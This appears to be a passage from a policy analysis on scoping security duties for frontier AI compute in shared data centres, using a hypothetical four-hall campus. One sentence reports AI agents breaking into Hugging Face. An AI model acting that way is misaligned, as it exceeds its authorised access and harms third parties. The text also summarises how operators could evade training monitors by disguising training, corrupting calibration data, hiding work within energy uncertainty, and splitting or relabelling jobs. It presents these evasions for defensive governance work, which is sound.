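These duties all depend on a list of the machines in scope, and on a busy cloud that list can go out of date within hours. Anthropic moves its machines between serving customers and running experiments, and SpaceX may want to take back the capacity it rents out and use it for Grok. An annual review like the one in the payment card standard would miss most such changes, so operators need to update the list whenever certain events happen.

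### Events that change a machine's status

| Event | What changes | When the change should take effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented machines move to frontier training | The machines, their storage and their administrators enter scope | Before the first weights arrive |
| A model crosses a capability threshold during training | Every machine that holds the model or a recent checkpoint enters scope | At the start of the run if the developer expects the crossing, otherwise at the test result |
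| A developer borrows capacity at peak demand | The borrowed machines enter scope | Before the model loads |
| A service fails over to another region | That region's machines, staff and landlord enter scope | When the operator chooses the region as a backup |
| Hardware retires or goes for repair | Drives and circuit boards leave scope | After erasure or destruction, and sign-off |

A model crossing a threshold is the hardest event to handle, because the cluster then holds a more dangerous model even though no machine has moved. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

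OpenAI had also stopped some work after its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some frontier training while staff strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. One large reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI also paused frontier model inference in research clusters for runs that could execute code. The company says meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

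Developers can't test a model continuously. Suppose a developer tests each time training compute doubles from 10^25 operations, which means testing at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 before reaching California's threshold of 10^26. If the test at 8 × 10^25 finds a dangerous capability, the model could have acquired it at any time since the test at 4 × 10^25. Every checkpoint saved between the two tests should therefore come into scope.

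### Bringing machines in and letting them go

NIST's advice to reset, reboot and check machines between jobs covers only part of what a change of status needs. I would require five steps before a machine enters scope:

1. Record its serial number, location, owner and administrators in the inventory.
2. Remove the previous tenant's data and accounts, and disconnect the machine from the ordinary management plane.
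3. Reinstall the firmware and check it against approved versions.
4. Have someone independent of the team that wants the capacity confirm the first three steps.
5. Issue the key that decrypts the weights.

The firmware check has to cover the baseboard management controller and the software that starts the machine, since Guo and Tomlinson list threats to both. The machine receives the key last, so that it never holds readable weights if it fails an earlier step.

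Release runs in roughly the opposite order:

1. Stop the job and destroy the machine's keys.
2. Erase its memory and local drives.
3. Reinstall the firmware.
4. Have an independent person confirm the work and search a sample of drives for readable data.
5. Update the inventory and return the machine to general use.

Destroying the encryption key quickly makes a large encrypted checkpoint unreadable, but only if no other copy of the key exists and no program saved the weights unencrypted. Each machine also needs its own key. If 500 servers share one, the operator can't destroy it to release one server without stopping the other 499. Software often can't erase a broken drive, so staff should destroy it on site rather than return it to the manufacturer for a refund.

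If entry and release each take four hours, borrowing a server for a six-hour peak occupies it for 14 hours. A region that takes over after a failure needs servers in less than four hours. In both cases the operator would do better to keep some machines permanently ready and in scope.

### How long should a machine stay in scope?

A regulator could label a machine permanently after its first frontier job, let the label follow the job, or keep the machine in scope for a minimum period after each use. Suppose a pool has 1,000 servers, and scheduling software picks 100 at random each day for frontier work. After a month, the number in scope would be:

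- permanent label: 1,000 × (1 − 0.9³⁰) ≈ 958
- label that follows the job: 100
- seven-day minimum, counting the day of use: 1,000 × (1 − 0.9⁷) ≈ 522

If the software always picked the same 100 servers, all three labels would cover exactly 100. The cautious labels therefore cover extra servers only when an operator spreads its frontier work across different servers, which gives the operator a good reason to keep that work on the same ones.

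A permanent label is the easiest to inspect, but it would keep a server under frontier rules for years after its last copy of a model had gone. A label that lasts only as long as the job can end too early, because weights can stay on a drive afterwards. A minimum period of coverage doesn't erase the weights, but it stops an operator from moving machines out of scope the night before an inspection and leaves time for someone to notice a theft.

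I would combine the last two. A machine would enter scope before the job starts and stay under the full set of duties until the release sign-off. For the next 90 days, the operator would have to keep the machine's logs and let an inspector examine the machine, but another customer could use it without any frontier duties.

### How an outsider could check the list

An inspector can start with allocation records, which show who had which machines and when. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify the hardware and hours on their bills, though they can give false names and addresses. That difficulty is much less reassuring when the provider is also the developer.

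Hardware attestation provides a second source. When a machine starts, a protected component measures the software it loads and signs a report with a key stored in the hardware. An inspector can compare the report with the approved versions to check whether the machine started as the operator claims. TEE.fail showed that an attacker with physical access can fake some of these reports. A genuine report also covers only the machine that sent it, so an operator could leave out undeclared machines by never requesting reports from them.

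A site visit can find those machines. If the records list 4,000 servers and all 4,000 send valid reports, but the inspector counts 4,200 in the hall, the operator has to explain the other 200. The electricity bill is also a rough check, since 200 servers with eight H100s each would draw up to about 2 megawatts. The inspector can make both checks under managed access.

Network taps, which copy passing traffic, could show more of what the machines are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think it would be very difficult to tap the links between individual chips. Links between servers or racks are slower and more standardised, so taps there are more practical but reveal less. Encryption can also hide the content. The paper also suggests that taps might be able to confirm that most of a cluster's memory holds particular data, such as random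 numbers. If that works, an inspector could check that an operator had cleared a released cluster's memory.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It leaves open how to find a hidden transmitter on the site. Such a device also couldn't show on its own which machines inside had done the work.

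### Recognising training from power and other signals

Researchers have recently tested whether a monitor can recognise training without seeing the code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a GPU's power cables to avoid relying on the chip's own reports.

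Both teams taught software to recognise examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter for a whole facility and looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, about once a second.

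| Study | Data | Result | Against disguised training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged | 43–87% detected in the hardest unfamiliar cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one GPU | 97% accuracy on AI models the software had not seen | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
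| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one GPU | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day under the strongest disguise |

All four studies tested disguises, unlike the older research cited by Heim and colleagues, which reported about 95% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari went furthest, running five rounds in which they improved the disguises and then the monitor. Their 43–87% figure comes from the last round, in which the evader could study how an earlier version of the monitor worked. The disguises in Kimpson's study did not adapt to his detector, so his perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks.

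Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. In the facility study, the strongest disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, though the researchers measured this on a very small model. A government with a secret programme might accept such a loss even if a developer racing its competitors would not.

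False alarms would be a serious problem. If Kimpson's rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours held for every chip in a cluster of 10,000, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 alarms an hour. The true rate could be much lower or higher, because the estimate is based on a single alarm and includes less than half an hour of serving. At facility level, a 1% error rate for each five-minute window means about three false alarms a day from one meter. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by combining a whole day's windows before accusing anyone. Other regular work, including some kinds of serving, can still register as training.

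An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work was undeclared. The alarm sounded almost continuously during ordinary scientific-style computing that nobody had declared. The monitor can also miss training. If an operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the declared work, the monitor may come to treat training as normal. In one test, corrupting about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold was enough to hide one disguised run completely, without causing any extra alarms. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recordings and later run known training jobs to test the monitor.

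Rahman and Tajdari's method depends on readings from a chip that the operator controls. They want hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signs them so nobody can replay old ones, and verifies the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the protected readings and verified firmware do not yet exist. Without them, the method suits a provider checking its tenants better than a regulator checking a provider.

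The same study found that a power meter is poor at measuring how much hidden computing took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the meter can't see any of them. Ignoring fans and other overheads, the most that an operator could hide, as a share of the machine's capacity, is roughly:

declared share × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

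A power meter alone can't show that a customer stayed below a compute threshold, because an operator can hide work within the uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses. Suppose the declared work fills half the capacity and could legitimately use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while a hidden operation uses 1 unit. The operator could then hide computing equal to 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 25% of capacity, provided it fits into the machine's free time. From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated a worst case of 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The limit falls to 5.9% if the inspector can rerun the declared work and the operator accepts other restrictions.

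None of these experiments took place on a frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight GPUs, and the facility study was a simulation. I would use classification to decide where to inspect, but would not penalise anyone based on an alarm alone.

### Splitting, relabelling and affiliates

Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use *compute structuring* to mean splitting or modifying jobs to avoid regulation. Heim and colleagues compare it to breaking up a bank transfer so that no single payment triggers a report. Seferis and Fist claim that their method can detect the scenarios they analysed, using information cloud providers could realistically have. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own machines, and disguise could prevent that.

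Jobs can run one after another as well as side by side. Suppose a developer runs ten jobs of 1.5 × 10^25 operations, each starting from the checkpoint the last one saved. Each job is far below 10^26, but the finished model took 1.5 × 10^26. A rule should therefore add up all the computing behind a model, and the developer should record which checkpoint each job started from. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise inspectors to assume that one organisation may be coordinating a cloud's many apparent customers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect the risk of structuring to grow as training spreads across clusters.

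An operator could also relabel training as serving. The label would be partly accurate for reinforcement learning, where many of the machines only generate attempts at tasks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become too similar to support a reliable boundary. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell them apart by number format, since developers have trained large models in low-precision formats too. They think it is more promising to monitor whether the weights in memory keep changing, but that this method is not ready yet.

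A better defence is to apply the duty to protect weights to every machine that holds them, so that an operator cannot avoid that duty by calling a training machine a serving machine. The label would still matter for other duties, such as notifying the regulator of a new training run. For those, the rule could define training as any work whose results change the weights, including generating a model's attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning.

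If a rule applies only to one company or to outside customers, a developer can avoid it by moving work to an affiliate. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, but a developer could instead use a joint venture that it doesn't legally control, or a supplier that depends on it for nearly all its income. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could adopt the stricter checks that banks make on risky customers, which can include commissioning reports on who ultimately owns a company.

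Ownership checks won't catch every arrangement, so the security duties should also apply to any company that receives the model's weights. Before a developer sends a model to another company, the recipient would have to register its machines and accept those duties. The developer would remain responsible until the recipient had done both. A joint venture with no revenue would then face the same requirements as its parent for as long as it held the model.

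### Monitoring without exposing tenants

Tenants can reasonably object that monitoring reveals their business. Rahman and Tajdari reply, correctly, that their readings of physical signals contain no weights, training data or program code. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used such signals to recover a model's architecture and weights, and even users' text. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some technical records could expose details of a customer's data.

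Less detailed measurements may be enough. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded current 10 million times a second, but their detector worked nearly as well when they kept one reading in 256. Rahman and Tajdari needed only one set of readings a second, and the simulated facility meter worked at two readings a second. A regulator could set a maximum sampling rate and have an on-site device analyse the signal and send out only alarms. The device could delete the raw readings after a fixed period unless an alarm was under investigation. Where the provider competes with the developer, the alarms should go to an independent auditor.

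If confidential computing ever lets a tenant prove a single fact about a job, the most useful fact for deciding which machines the rules cover would be that a machine holds no frontier model. That is harder to prove than that approved software is present, because the proof has to cover everything on the machine.

Zoning is a simpler way to reduce the privacy problem, because sensors in the frontier hall don't measure the bank's servers next door, while a meter for the whole building would. Kimpson's method also needs a complete list of permitted work. One developer could supply that list for its own hall, but a provider couldn't compile one for thousands of ordinary customers.

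## Four scoping rules applied to one shared campus

Depending on its wording, a scoping rule could cover every AI chip on a shared campus or none of them. The campus in this example is hypothetical, because operators don't publish this much detail about real ones. One cloud provider runs four data halls in a single building:

- Hall A has 50,000 H100-class chips training a frontier model.
- Hall B has 20,000 that alternate weekly between the developer's experiments and rentals to other customers.
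- Hall C has 10,000 that serve the model beside other tenants' work.
- Hall D has ordinary storage and processors, with no AI chips.

One management plane controls all four halls. The site has 300 staff, and another 40 administrators work remotely. The counts depend on six further assumptions, all invented:

1. Each chip hall has its own fast network, and no link between halls is faster than 100 Gbit/s.
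2. Hall B's experiments use recent checkpoints of the frontier model, so its machines hold weights in the developer's weeks.
3. The model occupies 6,000 chips in Hall C at any time, but scheduling software can move it to any of the 10,000.
4. Hall D stores copies of the checkpoints and houses the management plane's own servers.
5. Every site badge opens every hall, and every administrator can change every machine.
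6. Each rule covers anyone among the 340 who can enter an in-scope area without an escort or administer an in-scope machine.

### What each rule covers

The whole-site rule covers everything on a site where anyone trains or serves a frontier model. The capacity rule uses the test from the 2023 executive order (10^20 operations per second, counted here in dense 8-bit arithmetic) to trigger security duties instead of reporting duties. Asset tracing starts from the machines that hold weights and adds every system that could control them.

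For the version of tracing with zones, the operator first moves the checkpoints from Hall D to Hall A, confines the model to 6,000 chips in a locked part of Hall C, and puts the management servers in a locked room. It also wipes and checks Hall B's machines at each changeover and limits unescorted access to 90 of the 300 site staff. Keeping two people on duty at all times in each of the four protected areas takes at least 36 staff, so 90 leaves room for guards, repair technicians and holidays.

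| Rule | Chips in scope | Halls in scope | Staff in scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole site | 80,000 | All four | 340 |
| Capacity of 10^20 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Tracing without separation | 80,000 | All four | 340 |
| Tracing with zones | 76,000 in the developer's weeks, 56,000 in rental weeks | A, part of C, one room in D, and B in the developer's weeks | 130 |

Tracing without separation produces the same totals as the whole-site rule, because any machine on the shared network might be able to take over the management plane. But tracing would also extend beyond the campus, for example to a machine in another city that builds the provider's firmware.

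Zones take only 4,000 chips out of scope in the developer's weeks, because the frontier model uses most of this campus. They have a larger effect on staff, taking 210 of the 340 out of scope. The 130 who remain in scope are 90 on-site staff and all 40 remote administrators, who still share one management plane.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) gives a similar example in which payment card systems and an office network share login, backup and update services. The shared services are fully in scope. The office network is out of scope only if tests show that nobody there can use those services to reach the card systems. Under this rule, the operator of the hypothetical campus would have to test whether a customer renting Hall B could reach the weights through the management plane.

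The guidance also has an example that suits the remote administrators, in which an administrator manages both card systems and ordinary ones from a workstation on the office network. The workstation is in scope but the network around it isn't, because the administrator can reach the card systems only through a hardened server. The campus could bring 40 workstations into scope in the same way without covering the offices or homes where they stand. Each administrator would also need a separate account for the frontier machines. The guidance recommends limiting accounts in this way because its examples don't deal with an attacker who steals an administrator's account on the ordinary network.

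### How the capacity rule depends on the arithmetic

The capacity rule covers nothing in the first table, but a different number format or a faster cable would change that. The table below shows the halls' combined capacity in operations per second, with totals above the threshold in bold.

| Halls added together | Chips | Dense 16-bit (BF16) | Dense 8-bit (FP8) | Sparse 8-bit (FP8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
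| A | 50,000 | 4.9 × 10^19 | 9.9 × 10^19 | **2.0 × 10^20** |
| A and B | 70,000 | 6.9 × 10^19 | **1.4 × 10^20** | **2.8 × 10^20** |
| A, B and C | 80,000 | 7.9 × 10^19 | **1.6 × 10^20** | **3.2 × 10^20** |

At dense 8-bit precision, Hall A is 531 chips, or 67 eight-chip servers, short of the threshold. At 16 bits, all three chip halls combined are below it. At sparse 8-bit precision, Hall A alone is at almost twice the threshold. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the sparse figures in its main table and gives the dense ones only in a note, so an inspector who missed the note would conclude that Hall A is above the threshold.

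The phrase "H100-class" could also cover a slower version of the chip, the H100 PCIe. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page for users of a computing cluster, lists that version at 1,513 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second instead of 1,979 trillion. At that speed, every total stays on the same side of the threshold, but Halls A and B together exceed it by only 6%.

Whether the order covers the halls depends on the links between them as well as the chips inside. If the provider gave one storage server in Hall D a link faster than 100 Gbit/s to each of Halls A and B, those two halls would count as a single cluster under the order's test. With performance measured at dense 8-bit precision, this storage upgrade would bring 70,000 chips into scope, along with all 340 staff, whose badges and accounts work everywhere.

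### Changing one fact at a time

**Hall B joins the training run.** The developer takes Hall B full time and connects it to Hall A with fast links. The capacity rule now covers 70,000 chips at dense 8-bit precision, but still none at 16 bits. Under zoned tracing, Hall B stays in scope every week. The other two rules already covered it.

**The provider splits the management plane.** It builds a separate plane for the frontier machines, houses it in Hall A, and gives 12 of the 40 administrators access, enough to keep two on duty around the clock. Under zoned tracing, the other 28 administrators and the locked room in Hall D are no longer in scope. If nothing else separates the halls, splitting the plane changes nothing, because they still share a network, checkpoint storage and badges.

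**Twenty other regions serve the model.** Suppose each region's site has 5,000 chips and 100 staff. The model runs on 400 of the chips, in a locked area that 10 of the staff can enter without an escort. The same remote administrators manage every site. Each region's 400 chips hold complete copies of the model but perform about 7.9 × 10^17 dense 8-bit operations per second, less than 1% of the capacity threshold. Across the 20 regions, the whole-site rule adds 100,000 chips and 2,000 staff, while zoned tracing adds 8,000 chips and 200 staff.

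The table applies each change separately to the original campus. Where a cell has two chip totals, the first is for the developer's weeks and the second is for the rental weeks.

| Situation | Whole site | Capacity, dense 8-bit | Tracing without separation | Tracing with zones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original campus | 80,000 chips, 340 staff | None | 80,000 chips, 340 staff | 76,000 or 56,000 chips, 130 staff |
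| Hall B joins the run | No change | 70,000 chips, 340 staff | No change | 76,000 chips, 130 staff |
| Split management plane | No change | None | No change | 76,000 or 56,000 chips, 102 staff |
| Twenty more regions | 180,000 chips, 2,340 staff | None | 180,000 chips, 2,340 staff | 84,000 or 64,000 chips, 330 staff |

The regions would also be hard to secure to the strictest standard. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans publicly accessible systems, a rule that Hall C already breaks and every new region would break too. The draft also requires guards to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its protected material, so each of the twenty sites would need guards nearby.

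### Missed risk

The capacity rule misses the most. Hall A's chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 69 days if they averaged 34% of their maximum 16-bit speed, as Heim and colleagues assumed for large training runs. The developer could therefore train a model above California's threshold in a hall that the capacity rule does not cover. The rule also misses Hall C, which is below the capacity threshold in every number format in the table, although anyone who broke into it could steal the finished model.

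According to the Federal Register (2023), the 2023 order also required companies developing the largest models to report how they protected their training runs and weights, whatever the size of their clusters. But another provision, meant to make cloud providers report foreign customers' training runs, had an interim test that required both 10^26 operations and a cluster above the capacity threshold. A foreign developer in Hall A could have met the first condition but, at dense 8-bit precision, fallen short of the second.

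The whole-site rule protects the weights wherever they are on the campus, but does not cover the machine in another city that builds the firmware. If it covered only people who enter the building, it would also exclude the 40 remote administrators.

Tracing depends on a complete list of assets. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, the council's technology chief notes that companies investigated after breaches often hadn't known that the compromised systems held card data. Suppose a researcher copies a checkpoint to an ordinary server in Hall D and forgets about it. The server is in scope anyway if the campus isn't divided into zones, but if it is, the server is outside the protected areas and the copy gets no special protection until someone finds it. Zoned tracing therefore needs regular searches for stray copies, including on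 machines that are supposed to be out of scope.

### Burden on other customers

In rental weeks, other customers use 24,000 chips on the campus: all 20,000 in Hall B and 4,000 in Hall C. The whole-site rule and tracing without separation cover all these chips, plus everything in Hall D. The twenty regions would add 92,000 chips that have nothing to do with the model. The capacity rule puts no burden on these customers in the original case, but if fast links joined Halls A and B, it would cover the 20,000 chips in Hall B even while other customers were renting them.

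A broad rule could reduce this burden by matching duties to a system's function and location, as the PCI Security Standards Council does, but someone would still have to assess each machine.

Zoned tracing puts no other customer's chips in scope, but it reduces the computing time available. If wiping and checking Hall B takes four hours in each direction, the hall is idle for eight of every 336 hours, or 2.4% of the time. The provider could charge the developer for the lost time.

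### Ease of checking and gaming

The whole-site rule is the easiest to check because an inspector needs only a site plan and proof that a frontier model is present. A size trigger like the 100-megawatt one in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* would make the rule harder to apply. The campus's AI servers draw up to about 100 megawatts, so the result could depend on whether the regulator also counted the power used for cooling.

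An operator could try to evade the whole-site rule by fencing off Hall A and calling it a separate site, even though the management servers stayed in Hall D. Treating halls under common control as one site would prevent this, unless an independent landlord owned some of them.

The capacity rule is easy to check once the regulator has specified a number format, because the inspector can count chips and look at the links between halls. It is also the easiest to get around, because the operator can stop at 50,000 chips in Hall A, or give Hall B slower links and have the two halls exchange updates less often.

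Tracing takes more work to check because the inspector has to test what each connection allows. With zones, the number of changes is also a problem. Each of Hall B's 2,500 servers changes status 52 times a year, for a total of 130,000 changes, so an inspector could examine only a sample.

The operator's best opportunity to game zoned tracing is also in Hall B. If the developer claims that its experiments there use only small, harmless models, 20,000 chips stay out of scope every week. The inspector could check whether Hall B's machines had received keys that decrypt frontier weights, but a developer could evade that check by storing an unencrypted copy. A false label gains less under tracing without separation, because Hall B is in scope whatever the developer does there.

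### Which assumptions matter most

The capacity rule's result could be 0, 50,000, 70,000 or 80,000 chips, depending almost entirely on the number format and the links between halls. Neither affects the whole-site count. When the model spreads to other regions, that count grows according to the size of the sites there, so a developer that rented small dedicated sites would face a much smaller increase.

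If Hall B's experiments didn't use frontier weights and couldn't affect them, zoned tracing would cover 56,000 chips every week. If Hall C's scheduler could override its limit and place the model anywhere, the other 4,000 chips there would come back into scope. The reduction in the number of site staff covered depends on whose badges allow unescorted access. If all 300 kept that access, zoned tracing would cover the same 340 people as the whole-site rule.

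The zoned result depends most on the assumption that another customer's machine can't take over the shared management plane. If a test shows that one can, the zones no longer limit the scope, and the count returns to 80,000 chips, four halls and 340 staff. Splitting the management plane would reduce this risk as well as remove 28 administrators from the list, because the ordinary plane would no longer control any machine while that machine held frontier weights. Hall B would remain a weak point because its machines would have to switch between the two planes every week.
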